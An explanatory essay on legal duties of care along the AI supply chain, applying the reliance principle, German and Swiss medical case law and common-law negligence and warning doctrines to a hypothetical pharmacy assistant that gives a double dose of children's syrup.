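# Duties of care in the AI supply chain, from base model to end user

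## The parties in the chain and what each can see and control

An AI supply chain is the network of organisations that build an AI product and bring it into use. Most such products now involve several parties. One company trains a base model, a general-purpose model that others adapt or build on. A second may fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data to change how it behaves. A deployer puts the result into service for its staff or customers, and a user gives it a task or acts on its output. When the output hurts someone, a court has to decide who should have taken more care. Much of the answer depends on what each party could assume about the others. Under what lawyers call the reliance principle, a careful party may assume that others will do their part carefully unless there is reason to doubt it.

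Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) give the widest picture of how these organisations connect in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They started from 36 large model providers, ran web searches for every month from November 2022 to October 2026, and used a language model to extract relationships from over 13,000 documents. The resulting map covers about 9,700 actors. They call an organisation upstream of another if it supplies something that materially enables the other's AI work, and they call the recipient downstream. The links can run through more intermediaries than a customer would guess. ByteDance, for instance, appears in the data as reaching OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service. One company can also hold several positions, as OpenAI does when it trains models, sells access to them and runs its own chatbot. The map is based on public documents, so it omits private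 deals. It also has less coverage of organisations further from the big providers, so a chain of pharmacies would hardly appear.

### Who knows what

The base-model developer chooses the training data, tests the model before release and knows more than anyone else about where it fails. It can retrain the model, add safeguards or withdraw it, but it lacks knowledge of how the model will be used. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that fine-tuning modifies a model that already works, so its developer need not know how anyone will fine-tune it or for what purpose. With older systems made for a single task, the developer and customer often worked together, and both could foresee the likely harms.

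How much the developer sees after release depends on how it delivers the model. If customers use the model through the developer's servers, the developer can monitor what they do. According to *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), many developers already claim to monitor downstream activity, but they probably cannot predict or manage every risky modification, even of a closed model, whose parameters never leave the developer. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters others can download, run and alter, so the developer cannot monitor that use through its own servers.

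The fine-tuner knows its data and the trade for which it is adapting the model, but it often does not own the model or the computers used to train it. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the base developer supplies the model and computing power, and the downstream firm supplies specialist data and expertise. Neither side then sees the whole process. The developer may never have a specialist review the data, and the fine-tuner cannot inspect the model to see what the training changed. The fine-tuner can test the result, correct the data and train again. After delivery, it relies on its client's reports and, if it runs the service itself, any usage records it keeps.

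The deployer knows who will read the answers, what the shop sells, and what staff do when they are unsure. It decides how the product looks and which reference material the model can consult, and it writes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that accompany every question. *Position is Power* (2025) describes a hierarchy in which the base developer's instructions take precedence over the deployer's, and the deployer's over the user's. The deployer may therefore write its instructions without having seen the ones that override them. It also sees complaints and, if it keeps them, logs of real conversations, which makes it the first party likely to notice a pattern of errors.

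The user, whether a professional or a consumer, knows the task, including the facts that nobody typed in. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, credit users with the fullest understanding of how they will use the AI, and so of what happens if it fails, but note that they may know nothing of limitations that someone further back has already identified. A user can rephrase a question, check an answer or ignore it. Seeing one answer at a time, though, the user can hardly tell a rare slip from a habit. Reed and colleagues add a recipient, who feels the effect of the output without having had any part in producing it. (They also count the fine-tuner as a kind of deployer, and the EU's AI Act gives that word yet another meaning.)

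The chain also includes two lesser parties, hosts and tool suppliers. A host runs the model on its machines, and may be the developer, a cloud company or the deployer. Hosting can alter the model's behaviour, for example through quantization, which means storing the model's numbers at lower precision so that it costs less to run. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, by Neumann and Singh, lists quantization among the things that come between a base model and the finished application. A tool supplier provides something the AI system calls on, such as a drug database. An agent, an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, may select its tools while it runs, so a supplier may not know that it belongs to the chain, and the deployer may not have chosen the tool.

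### A wrong dose

Suppose developer A trains a base model. A's tests show that the model tends to answer questions that are missing a detail instead of asking for it. Firm B fine-tunes the model on pharmacy dialogues from shops that stocked only the weaker of two strengths of a children's fever syrup, so the staff give doses in millilitres and never mention the strength. Pharmacy chain C sells the stronger syrup, which has twice as much of the drug in each millilitre, and puts B's assistant on its counters and in its app. D asks how much to give a four-year-old. The assistant gives the correct dose for the weaker syrup, which is double the correct dose for the syrup D has. D may be a parent at home, or the pharmacist, who reads the figure off the screen and passes it on.

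B's dialogues were accurate in their original setting, and there is nothing wrong with C's syrup. The double dose is a combined risk, a danger that arises only when two parties' contributions, each sound alone, are brought together. Still, every party could have taken some precaution, and could skip it in good conscience only by assuming something about the others.

| Party | Precaution open to it | What it would have to assume if it did nothing |
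| --- | --- | --- |
| A, base developer | Tell customers that the model answers incomplete questions, or train it to ask back | B will test dosing questions with details missing, and C will keep a person between the answer and the patient |
| B, fine-tuner | Record which products the dialogues concern; test the assistant on every strength on sale | A's model copes with missing details, and C will compare the assistant with its own shelves |
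| C, deployer | Try the assistant on its own product list before launch; block dose answers until a pharmacist approves them | B's data covered both strengths, and whoever reads an answer will also read the label |
| D as pharmacist | Check the dose against the label or a reference book | C would not install an assistant that nobody had tested on C's stock |
| D as customer | Read the label; ask at the counter | The pharmacy stands behind the answers in its app |

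A relies on B's tests, B relies on A's model, both rely on C, and C relies on B. If C adds a product database, its supplier also joins the chain and assumes that somebody has checked that the assistant reads the strength column correctly.

### Four legal ideas

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, published in July 2026, sets out how a group of barristers think existing English law applies to cases like this. It is a statement of legal opinion and largely a forecast, because few AI cases have reached the courts. The taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between the companies in a chain. The general law matters for people who have no contract with A or B, such as a child who has swallowed too much syrup.

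A duty of care is the legal duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to others. A pharmacist owes one to the customer at the counter, and using software changes little. *AI liability*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, gives the taskforce's similar example of a radiologist, who owes the patient a duty with or without an AI tool. The duty is less certain further up the chain. The maker of a narrow tool may owe one if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely to exist, go unnoticed by the radiologist and cause harm. That would fit B fairly well. The taskforce thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty when harm comes from an unforeseeable or insufficiently tested use. A could argue this, but the argument would sound weak if A had run the fine-tuning on its own servers and knew what B's business was.

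Negligence is a failure to take the care that a duty of care requires, resulting in harm. The claimant must prove that the duty existed, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused the loss, and that the loss was sufficiently foreseeable. To decide whether there was a breach, a court compares the defendant with a reasonable person in the same position or, for a professional, with what a reasonable body of the profession would have done. A wrong figure on the screen therefore proves little by itself, and the court will also examine the testing and warnings behind it. The taskforce considers a professional who fails to oversee AI output likely to be negligent, so D the pharmacist is more exposed to liability than D the parent.

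The ordinary test of causation is whether the injury would have happened but for the defendant's breach. The child would probably have had the right dose if B had recorded the strength or if C had tried the assistant on its own stock, so both omissions can be causes. A's silence about the model's habit is a cause only if B or C would have acted on a warning. Causation can be hard to prove because the model's workings are opaque and the conversation may have left no record. A&O Shearman note that a court can draw inferences against a defendant whose failure to keep records created the doubt. Whittaker, who sat in the expert group behind the statement, adds in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts sometimes accept a material contribution to the damage where no single party was its "but for" cause.

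Under strict product liability, a manufacturer must pay if the injured person shows that its product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, however careful the manufacturer was. The summary in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that, under the new EU directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, and the maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the whole product. The recitals reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* list AI systems among the software that can be a product or a component. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring the directive into national law. British law is narrower. Whittaker reports that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 currently covers AI only when it is part of a physical product, so it would cover a dispensing robot but probably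 not C's app.

### What gets lost between the parties

Real products look much like the pharmacy case. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) use the example of an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One organisation trains the language model, and the app's developer fine-tunes it on data from two unrelated hospitals. They compare the result to a blended soup, because nobody can take a fine-tuned model apart and say which behaviour came from which contributor. Wang and colleagues expect this to make litigation longer and more expensive, since a court will have to reconstruct what each modification did.

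Good records would help, but often nobody has kept them. Hugging Face, the main public library of models, holds more than two million. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites research showing that the dependencies between language models are often implicit and poorly tracked. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) collects similar findings that careless version names and incomplete descriptions make a model's ancestry hard to verify. A deployer in C's position might be unable to find out which release of A's model it was running.

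Reed and colleagues give three reasons why knowledge of a risk fails to reach the user. A supplier may withhold it, most likely for commercial confidentiality. The supplier may not know it has created a risk. Or the risk may arise only in use, when several suppliers' technologies interact, as with the syrup. A duty to pass on warnings would help when a supplier withholds what it knows, but not when no supplier has seen the danger.

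Hopkins and colleagues put a number on one kind of loss. They imagine an employer who must explain why a hiring tool rejected someone, when several firms supplied parts of the tool. Each firm estimates how strongly each input pushed its own part's result up or down, and the next firm multiplies those estimates into its own. Every estimate carries some random error. In a chain of *d* models, they prove, the expected squared error at the bottom is at most

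C^(d−1) × (error at the top) + K × (1 + C + … + C^(d−2)),

where C and K depend on the size of the explanations and the amount of noise. If C is greater than one, the bound grows exponentially with the length of the chain. In simulations with small neural networks and artificial data, the chained explanations drifted further from the true ones as the chain grew longer and as each model drew on more suppliers. A rejected applicant who followed the chained explanation would also have had to change more to reverse the decision. The authors take this as a warning about passing information of any kind. That goes beyond the theorem, which concerns numerical explanations and not, say, a written safety notice. But the cause they identify, that a downstream firm cannot open the upstream model and must take its supplier's account of it, holds for B and C too.

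Control is lost along the chain as well as knowledge. In a second experiment, the same researchers trained over 10,000 image classifiers. They penalised some base models for treating groups unequally, then fine-tuned the models under various fairness penalties. The base model's training did more to determine the available trade-offs between accuracy and fairness than the fine-tuner's choice of fairness rule did. A fine-tuner could undo the upstream choice, but this made results worse elsewhere. The experiment used bird photographs and a modest network, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about language models. Even so, the result makes it unsafe for A to assume that B can repair whatever A leaves unsuitable.

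Testing each component separately does not show what happens when they interact. Neumann and Singh give the hypothetical example of a company's support chatbot. An employee writes of feeling overwhelmed, and a database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service then classifies the case as a mental health crisis, a language model writes a response to a crisis, and a formal report is filed. An audit of the language model alone would find that it responded sensibly to its input. An audit of the whole application might catch the bad outcome without showing which component produced it. They argue for audits that trace the interactions between components, which would require access that no single party typically has at present.

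A, B, C and D each act on partial information, and none of them could check everything, so they have to make assumptions about one another. Which of these assumptions is a party entitled to make?

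## The reliance principle and its limits in case law

German and Swiss law answer that question with the reliance principle, or *Vertrauensgrundsatz*, where common-law countries use several narrower doctrines. The principle began in traffic law. A driver on a main road may pass a side street at normal speed, assuming that a car waiting there will keep waiting. Traffic would hardly move if every driver had to prepare for every mistake others might make. Article 26 of the Swiss Road Traffic Act limits this assumption by requiring special care around children and frail or elderly people, and wherever there are signs that another road user will not behave correctly.

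*Trusting Robots*, De Snaijer's chapter on robot-assisted surgery under Swiss criminal law, explains that the reliance principle now applies in medicine too. The principle gives each member of a team a sphere of responsibility and limits that person's duty of care to it, so nobody has to keep assessing the risks everyone else is taking. The practical reason is that repeating every test a colleague has already done would be slow and expensive, as *Vertrauen und Misstrauen in der horizontal arbeitsteiligen Medizin* (Deutsch 2010), a survey of German cases on trust between doctors, points out.

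Deutsch also explains that reliance helps determine whether someone was negligent at all, and is more than a way of passing on blame afterwards. The German Civil Code defines negligence as a failure to take the care that ordinary dealings require. If those dealings allow a doctor to rely on a colleague, a doctor who does so has taken the required care, even if the colleague made a mistake. However, the law sets the standard, and a careless habit does not lower it by becoming common in a profession.

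The reliance principle changed when it was extended from road traffic to medicine. Two drivers at a crossroads cannot discuss their plans and have little more than the traffic rules to go on, whereas two doctors can talk to each other, and German courts expect them to.

### When a party may rely

The German and Swiss material supports a test with five conditions, although no court recites them as a checklist. A party may rely on another if

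1. the two have separate tasks;
2. the relying party has done its own part carefully;
3. the other party is qualified for its part;
4. there is no concrete sign that the other party has made a mistake; and
5. what the other party supplies is plausible on its face.

Several cases in Deutsch's survey show why the reliance principle requires separate tasks. An anaesthetist may trust the surgeon to have asked whether the patient has eaten recently, and may trust the urologists to keep a close watch on a child who still has an infusion line in a central vein, because those jobs belong to someone else. But when a check is the job of two parties, neither may skip it because the other will probably do it. In one case, a woman who had received the anaesthetic halothane during a caesarean section needed a second operation on the wound, received halothane again and died of liver failure. Laboratory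 tests would have shown that her liver was vulnerable. The surgeon and the anaesthetist at the second operation should both have ordered them, but each had relied on the other. The Federal Court of Justice (the Bundesgerichtshof or BGH, Germany's highest court for civil and criminal cases) treated both as liable.

The second condition prevents a careless party from using a partner's mistake as an excuse. In another of Deutsch's cases, an eye doctor sent a child to a clinic to have the tear ducts flushed. The clinic flushed them and came to suspect glaucoma, a disease that can damage the optic nerve, but did not tell the eye doctor. A referring doctor may expect such a report, but this one should have thought of glaucoma without it, and the BGH made the doctor and the clinic share the loss.

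A careless party cannot assume, as a careful one may, that others will be careful. Deutsch writes that someone who negligently causes an injury is normally also liable for the extra harm when a later doctor makes an ordinary mistake in treating it. Only a serious error by the later doctor breaks the link between the original negligence and the extra harm. A court in Hamm found such a break where a dermatologist would otherwise have been liable over a suspected rubella infection, but the gynaecologist who later looked after the pregnancy did no rubella tests at all.

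As for qualifications, a court in Cologne allowed a doctor in private practice to rely on the diagnosis of a hospital that had better staff and equipment. Here too, the doctor could no longer have relied on the diagnosis once there was obvious reason to doubt it.

The BGH considered how strong the doubts must be in a criminal case decided on 13 August 2025, *Körperverletzung mit Todesfolge im Zusammenhang mit ärztlicher Heilbehandlung unter Vollnarkose* (2025). An 18-year-old with badly decayed teeth and a great fear of dentists had agreed to extensive repairs in a single session under general anaesthetic. The dentist expected about six hours of treatment and eight hours of anaesthesia. She brought in an anaesthetist whom she considered very experienced. He worked without an assistant, an ECG monitor, a ventilator or a capnometer, which measures the carbon dioxide in a patient's breath, and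 he did not mention that this fell below the minimum standard. The teeth needed more work than the dentist had expected. After eight and a half hours the patient's oxygen level dropped, and he died that evening from fluid in the lungs.

The trial court in Hamburg convicted the anaesthetist but acquitted the dentist, reasoning that nobody can expect a dentist to know what equipment an anaesthetist needs. The BGH agreed that doctors from different specialties may rely on each other without checking each other's work, since a duty to supervise one another would defeat the purpose of dividing it, but only while there are no recognisable grounds for serious doubt. In the BGH's view, the trial court had ignored an obvious reason for doubt, the length of the operation, and had argued partly as if this were a short anaesthetic. The longer an anaesthetist works alone, the more likely a human error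 becomes, and the more the missing monitors and helpers matter. The dentist herself had told the patient's mother that she still had to ask an anaesthetist whether such a long treatment was medically justifiable. The BGH quashed the acquittal and ordered a new trial, but did not itself find the dentist guilty.

The BGH did not require the dentist to know the anaesthetist's equipment list. But the length of the procedure may count against her, because it was part of her own side of the work and alarmed even the patient's mother, who had no medical training. She also could not point to earlier anaesthetics in her practice that had gone well, since nothing suggested that any had lasted as long. A company that buys a technical product is in a similar position. It may be excused for not understanding the supplier's field, but it knows when it is planning an unusual use, and past success with ordinary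 uses is then poor evidence that the unusual one will go well.

The fifth condition requires at least a brief look at what a colleague supplies. Deutsch calls this a cursory check and cites a case in which a doctor covering for a colleague on holiday had to make one, although numerous earlier lapses had already ruled out trust there. In *Rechtsverbindlichkeiten im OP-Bereich zu Beginn des neuen Millenniums*, an overview of legal duties in operating theatres, Hölzer, Striegel and Winter (2000) likewise say that doctors must check whether a colleague's information is plausible. They add that anyone who notices an obvious failing must ensure it is corrected, whichever specialty it came from.

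The brief look can be reconciled with the BGH's remark that doctors need not check each other's work if it covers only the result they receive, such as a blood group or a dose, and not how the colleague produced it. If no such look were required, the fourth condition would reward people for not looking at the result.

### Equals, seniors and juniors

Surgeons and anaesthetists have a horizontal division of labour, in which neither can give the other orders. In a vertical division of labour, a senior gives orders to a junior. The reliance principle also applies there, because hospitals could not function otherwise, but the senior keeps a duty to select, instruct and supervise the junior.

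How much supervision a junior needs depends on their training, experience and reliability. Hölzer and colleagues give some examples. A surgeon may let an assistant open the abdomen or close the wound, but must find out whether the assistant is qualified and give enough guidance. An anaesthetist may not leave a beginner in sole charge of a high-risk patient. Doctors may not delegate a blood transfusion to non-medical staff, but preparing the instruments is the theatre nurse's own job. If a senior selects or supervises a junior carelessly and the patient comes to harm, the senior answers for the junior's mistake. But De Snaijer stresses that neither kind of division requires constant control.

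The boundary between the two can blur, as Deutsch notes of neighbouring specialties such as neurology and neurosurgery. In the pharmacy example, the developer A, the fine-tuner B and the pharmacy chain C deal with one another mostly as equals, though a contract may give one of them a say in another's work. The relation between C and its pharmacists is vertical.

Juniors can rely on seniors too. A case from an eye clinic in Nuremberg shows how far this goes. The clinic had no regular night service, but a junior doctor near the end of his first year of specialist training had offered to come in at night if needed, without extra pay. In March 2017 the chief physician operated on a 70-year-old man's eye and left for a holiday the next day. That night the patient complained of pain and failing sight. The junior examined him at about three in the morning and telephoned the chief physician. As they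 agreed on the call, he gave the patient drugs and examined the eye again at nine. By then there was pus in it. After another call he had the patient transferred to a larger hospital, where doctors found an infection inside the eye. The patient is now practically blind in that eye.

In *Haftung bei nicht hinreichender Einrichtung eines fachärztlichen Nachtdienstes im Krankenhaus* (2024), the Higher Regional Court in Nuremberg (OLG Nürnberg) dismissed the claim against the junior doctor. It made no allowance for his inexperience, since a trainee who treats patients on his own responsibility must meet the standard of a specialist. But he had examined the patient defensibly, consulted the chief physician and followed the advice. The court held that he would have been at fault for taking on a task beyond his abilities if he should have had misgivings and foreseen the danger to the patient. Here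 he had been able to reach the chief physician both times, the chief physician had not told him that a telephone call was insufficient, and there was no concrete sign that the patient would go without adequate specialist help.

The Nuremberg court held the clinic liable and set the damages for pain and suffering at €50,000. It reasoned that the clinic should have told the patient about the poor night cover, and that without this information his consent to the operation was invalid. On the clinic's appeal, the BGH overturned the award on 25 November 2025 (*Haftung eines Krankenhausträgers aus Organisationsverschulden bei einem unzureichend organisierten augenärztlichen Nachtdienst*, 2025, VI ZR 51/24). It held that the duty to inform patients covers the risks of proper treatment, not faults in a hospital's organisation. The clinic may still have to pay for the fault itself, but only if the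 poor night cover caused the harm. The Nuremberg court had left that question open, and the BGH sent that part of the case back.

The appeal did not concern the junior, so the decision in his favour stands. His inexperience can still count against the clinic because, under the German Civil Code, courts presume that a treating person's lack of qualification caused the patient's harm unless the clinic proves otherwise. The junior could rely on his chief physician, but the clinic could not treat the junior's willingness to help as proof of his competence.

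The reliance principle protects a junior doctor only while the advice they follow seems sound. *JUS-Letter* (2025), a legal newsletter from the German anaesthetists' professional association (BDA), refers to a duty to object when acting on orders.

### The oxygen and the cautery

On 26 January 1999 (VI ZR 376/97), the BGH ruled on an accident that the five conditions would not have prevented. During a woman's eye operation, the anaesthetist gave her pure oxygen as part of the anaesthetic while the surgeon used a thermocautery, a hot instrument that seals bleeding vessels. Things catch fire far more easily and burn more fiercely in pure oxygen than in air, and an explosion burned the patient's face. Hölzer and colleagues report that the BGH held both doctors liable.

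The surgeon could plausibly have argued that the gas supply was the anaesthetist's responsibility, and the anaesthetist that the choice of instrument was the surgeon's. Both were specialists with separate tasks, and someone who inspected either doctor's work alone might have found nothing wrong with it.

Hölzer and colleagues explain that this is not enough because the reliance principle applies only to risks that belong exclusively to one doctor's field. If a risk arises because doctors are working together, both must rule out dangers from incompatible methods, especially when the danger comes from something the doctors fully control. Nobody can fully control how a patient's body reacts to surgery, but one of these doctors controlled the flow of oxygen and the other the hot instrument.

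It makes sense to hold both liable, because either could have prevented the fire by telling the other what they were about to do. If each could have escaped liability by showing that their own work was sound, the patient would have borne the loss from an accident that was easy to avoid. The flaw lay in how their work combined, so they needed to compare plans, and inspecting each other's work more closely would have helped little.

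Reliance therefore does not cover combined risks. For these, the parties have a duty to inform each other and coordinate. The BGH returned to this duty in the dentist's case. The anaesthetist could prepare only for the length of treatment that the dentist had first announced, so the new trial court will have to examine whether and when the dentist told him that it would take longer.

Weißauer (1984), in *Zusammenarbeit bei der operativen Patientenversorgung*, a commentary on how anaesthetists and orthopaedic surgeons should work together, observes that the risks of dividing up medical work weigh more heavily the more closely the specialists' measures interlock. The danger was still present in LG Hof's *Kompensation einer rechtsstaatswidrigen Verfahrensverögerung von 3 Jahren und 1 Monat* (2023), a negligent homicide case about a laser used to cut a silicone stent in a patient's windpipe.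 Silicone can burn, and the regional court in Hof treated the failure to lower the oxygen concentration beforehand as a serious error.

A risk counts as combined when nobody has fallen short of the standards of their own field and the two contributions are still dangerous together. Without this limit, the exception could cover almost any risk, because almost any accident in a team involves more than one person's work. If a laboratory reports the wrong blood group and a surgeon orders a transfusion based on it, the harm needs both of them, but the mistake is the laboratory's and the surgeon may rely on the result. The halothane case also involved an ordinary mistake, a missing test, which was the job of two people.

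The exception has another limit, because Hölzer and colleagues refer to the methods that the participants plan to use. Each party must therefore find out enough about the other's plans to spot a clash, but it need not foresee every way a stranger might use its work.

### Relying on a machine

De Snaijer concludes that under present Swiss law a surgeon cannot rely on a robot as they would on a colleague. This is not explicit in any statute or judgment, but the reliance principle has so far applied only to human behaviour, and she thinks it safe to assume that it does not extend to robots. Her main reason is that a robot cannot be criminally responsible.

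That matters little for a device such as the DaVinci, whose instruments the surgeon moves with joysticks and pedals. De Snaijer treats it as an extension of the surgeon's hands. The issue matters more for robots that do part of the work themselves. STAR stitches soft tissue and needs no human help in 60 per cent of cases. CARLO cuts bone with a laser and uses sensors to check that all is going well. The surgeon must watch such a robot throughout and be ready to take over. A surgeon who overrides one of its warnings needs a valid, documented reason.

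De Snaijer accepts supervision in general but objects to a duty to check every small movement, which would require superhuman attention and waste the time the robot is supposed to save. She also argues that a surgeon who uses the robot risks prosecution if it causes an injury, while one who operates by hand may fall below the standard of care if the robot would have done better. She may overstate this dilemma, since by her own account a surgeon is not criminally negligent if a careful colleague in the same position could not have regained control in time.

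De Snaijer proposes basing trust on certification. Once a competent authority had certified a robot as safe, the surgeon could rely on it within the usual limits, but would still have to step in at signs of a defect and inform the patient about the risks. Until then, a principle of distrust would apply. A surgeon would carry more responsibility for a robot still in trials or with only a lower level of approval. De Snaijer compares this with the extra care people owe when working with a newcomer. She gives the European CE mark as an example of a suitable certificate, but acknowledges that the law does not yet accept it as a sufficient basis for trust. Manufacturers can assess many products for the CE mark themselves, but a robot for a Swiss operating theatre needs a certificate from an independent body.

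De Snaijer acknowledges that extending the reliance principle to robots can leave nobody responsible. If a certified robot cuts in the wrong place, the surgeon is innocent because the reliance was justified, and the robot cannot be guilty because it is a machine. She responds that the manufacturer must keep up with the state of science and continue checking the robot after its release, and that the manufacturer or the person in charge of maintenance could face prosecution if it malfunctions. She adds that criminal law already tolerates some risk in surgery, and she sees no reason to treat robots differently.

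This narrows the gap but does not close it, because a robot may still make a mistake even when everyone has done their job properly. That seems acceptable in criminal law, since people should not go to prison for harm that reasonable care would not have prevented, whether or not a robot was involved. Compensation is a separate matter, because strict product liability does not depend on carelessness.

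As a basis for trust, a certificate serves much the same purpose as a colleague's qualifications, the third condition of the test. But it cannot show that a particular result is plausible, and a certificate for one device may not cover its use alongside another. In the 1999 case, the oxygen supply and the cautery could each have had a valid certificate that did not cover their combined use.

De Snaijer's argument also covers less than AI developers might hope. She defines a robot as something that acts physically on the world, which excludes pure software such as B's pharmacy assistant. Her main argument also leaves out machines that keep learning, though in her conclusion she suggests that surgeons should arguably be able to rely on certified ones too. If a court did apply her scheme to the assistant, C would have to start by distrusting it, since nobody in the example has certified anything.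 C would do better to argue that it relied on B, the firm that trained and sold the assistant, because a court could assess that argument under the ordinary test without any new law about machines.

### The test applied to B and C

B's dialogues came from shops that stocked only the weaker syrup, but C sells the stronger one. Each company assumed the other had accounted for the difference.

| Condition | May B rely on C? | May C rely on B? |
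| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate tasks | Yes. C decides what it sells. | Yes. B chose the dialogues. |
| Own part done carefully | Doubtful. B kept no record of which products the dialogues concerned. | Doubtful. C did not try the assistant on its own product list. |
| Partner qualified | Yes. A pharmacy chain knows its medicines. | Probably, if B has experience with pharmacy software. |
| No concrete sign of error | Not if B had seen C's product list. | Not if C knew which shops the dialogues came from. |
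| Plausible on its face | Not if C's order left open which products it sells. | No. A pharmacist should notice a dose in millilitres that comes without a strength. |

On these facts, neither reliance looks safe. C's is the weaker because noticing things like the missing strength is a core part of its own profession's job. C is also in something like the dentist's position, since it knows what is on its shelves even if it doesn't understand fine-tuning, which it need not.

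Suppose, though, that both companies had been more careful. B kept good records and tested the assistant thoroughly on the weaker syrup. C tried it on a sample of products that happened not to include the syrup, and every answer gave a strength. All five conditions might then hold, and the child could still receive a double dose. That would be a combined risk, as with the oxygen and the cautery, so neither company could defend itself by blaming the other.

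The rule from the 1999 case would have required B to tell C which products the dialogues covered, and C to tell B what it sells. Two short lists would have been enough. If one company was in charge of the whole project, it would have had to make sure this exchange took place. Hölzer and colleagues similarly say that a surgeon who coordinates the planning of a robot-assisted operation is ultimately responsible for how the specialties work together.

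The comparison is imperfect because the two doctors stood at the same table and could see the patient, whereas B may never have visited one of C's shops. A court would have to decide whether B could have foreseen the clash. That should not be hard here, because medicines often come in several strengths and B built its product for pharmacies. It would be much harder if the fault lay in a quirk of the model that neither B nor C had any reason to suspect.

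## Common-law rules on relying on the next party

English and American courts have dealt with reliance case by case, in disputes about railways, buses, asbestos and ships' pumps. Their answers are close to the German ones, but American courts have examined in much more depth whether a supplier that knows of a danger may leave its customer to pass on the warning. That question hardly comes up in the cases about doctors.

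### May one assume that others will be careful?

In 1907 a company with a factory in Grand Meadow, Minnesota, was making tow, a coarse fibre, from flax straw. It kept the straw in about 230 stacks beside a railway line. On a windy day in April, sparks from a passing locomotive set fire to the straw, and every stack burned. The jury found that the engine driver had been careless, but that the company had been careless too, because its stacks stood within a hundred feet of the track. Under the law as the trial judge explained it, the company could recover nothing because of its own carelessness.

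The US Supreme Court decided the dispute in *Le Roy Fibre Company v. Chicago, Milwaukee & St. Paul Railway* (1914). Justice McKenna, writing for the majority, held that Le Roy had to guard its straw against the risks of a carefully run railway, but not a carelessly run one. Otherwise, he reasoned, the railway's wrongdoing would limit how its neighbours could use their own land, and the same limit could extend to houses and farms, which can also burn.

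Justice Holmes agreed that people may generally assume their neighbours will not be negligent, but he thought the majority had overlooked distance. If the straw lay so close that even a well-managed train was likely to set it alight, its owner could not make the railway pay just because this train was badly managed. Holmes would have let a jury decide whether seventy feet was too near. His point applies well to supply chains, where the first question should be whether the danger would exist even if the other party were careful. If it would, assuming that the other party will be careful is of little use, which is also why the two doctors in the oxygen and cautery case could not rely on each other.

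The House of Lords was less willing to let drivers rely on other people's care in *London Passenger Transport Board v. Upson* (1949). A London bus hit Annie Upson while she was crossing Baker Street, although the lights were in the bus's favour. Pedestrian Law Scotland's *London Passenger Transport Board v Upson* explains that another vehicle, stopped at the crossing, hid her and the bus from each other. Commercial Motor's *When Pedestrians Must Pay* quotes Lord Greene, then Master of the Rolls, as saying in 1947 that a driver may assume pedestrians will obey the lights, subject to the ordinary duty to take care if one is in fact crossing. But the Lords dismissed London Transport's appeal, as Commercial Motor's *L.T.E. Loses Lords Appeal on Crossings* reported. Lord Uthwatt rejected the view that drivers may count on others to be careful. In his view, a driver need not foresee every folly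 but must allow for those that experience shows to be common. Lord du Parcq had said much the same in a shipping case the year before, in a passage cited in *Contributory Negligence*, by the barristers' chambers Farrar's Building.

*Upson* is weaker authority on negligence than it may sound here, because Mrs Upson also relied on regulations about how drivers must approach a crossing. The case note *London Passenger Transport Board v Upson* quotes Lord Wright's warning not to confuse a claim for breach of statutory duty with a claim in negligence.

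The American and English decisions conflict less than they seem to. The fibre company was risking its own straw, while the bus driver was risking somebody else's life, and courts can reasonably expect more suspicion from a party whose misplaced trust will hurt others. This explains the decisions better than how common each hazard was, since sparks from steam engines were a familiar nuisance, as jaywalking was. In the pharmacy example, developer A, fine-tuner B and pharmacy chain C are all in the bus driver's position. Only the parent at home resembles the fibre company, and the resemblance is partial because the child drinks the syrup.

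A middle position is probably the best short statement of the common-law rule. In *Whicher v. Phinney* (1942), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, drew on New Hampshire decisions to hold that a driver could assume others would drive with due care if nothing indicated the contrary, but not that they would drive perfectly. As in the German test, the driver may rely on others only if there are no warning signs.

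English judges also distinguish between failing to remove a danger and creating one. Lady Justice Yip (2026) explained the distinction in *TFL v Young & Upitis*, an appeal about a London cycle track whose raised kerb two cyclists had mistaken for a painted white line in the dark. A highway authority has no general duty to remove every hazard or warn of it, let alone to protect road users from their own carelessness. But if it creates a danger by a positive act, it may owe the same duty as anyone else. Yip saw no real tension between the rule that nobody need warn of obvious dangers and the rule that a duty, once it exists, extends to careless road users. A company that releases a model has acted, so if the model turned out to be dangerous, the company would have created the danger rather than merely failed to remove it.

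### When a supplier may leave the warning to its customer

Between 1969 and 1979, William Webb handled asbestos cement pipe as a warehouseman and truck driver for a California pipe dealer. The pipe left a dusty residue and carried no warning label. In 2011 doctors diagnosed him with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer caused by asbestos. The pipe came from Johns-Manville, the country's oldest and largest maker of asbestos products. It contained traces of crocidolite, the most toxic kind of asbestos, because Johns-Manville recycled scraps of its other products. A broker, Special Electric, had arranged crocidolite shipments from a South African mine to Johns-Manville's plants but never handled the material.

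Webb and his wife sued. The jury put 49 per cent of the fault on Johns-Manville, 18 per cent on Special Electric and the rest on others. The trial judge then overrode the verdict against Special Electric, which had argued that it had no duty to warn a customer as knowledgeable as Johns-Manville. The Supreme Court of California decided the appeal in *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016).

The court started from a broad duty. Everyone in a product's chain of distribution must warn of risks that they know of or could know of, and that includes the supplier of a raw material. But a supplier of raw material may have no way to reach the people who will eventually handle the finished product. California therefore adopted the sophisticated intermediary doctrine, under which a supplier can discharge its duty to those people by relying on a knowledgeable buyer. The supplier has to prove two things:

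1. It gave the buyer adequate warnings, or sold to a buyer that it knew was aware, or should have been aware, of the specific danger.
2. It actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn the people further down the chain.

The buyer's expertise can replace a warning only under the first heading. The court refused to treat expertise alone as enough, because a buyer may know everything about a danger and still not tell anyone.

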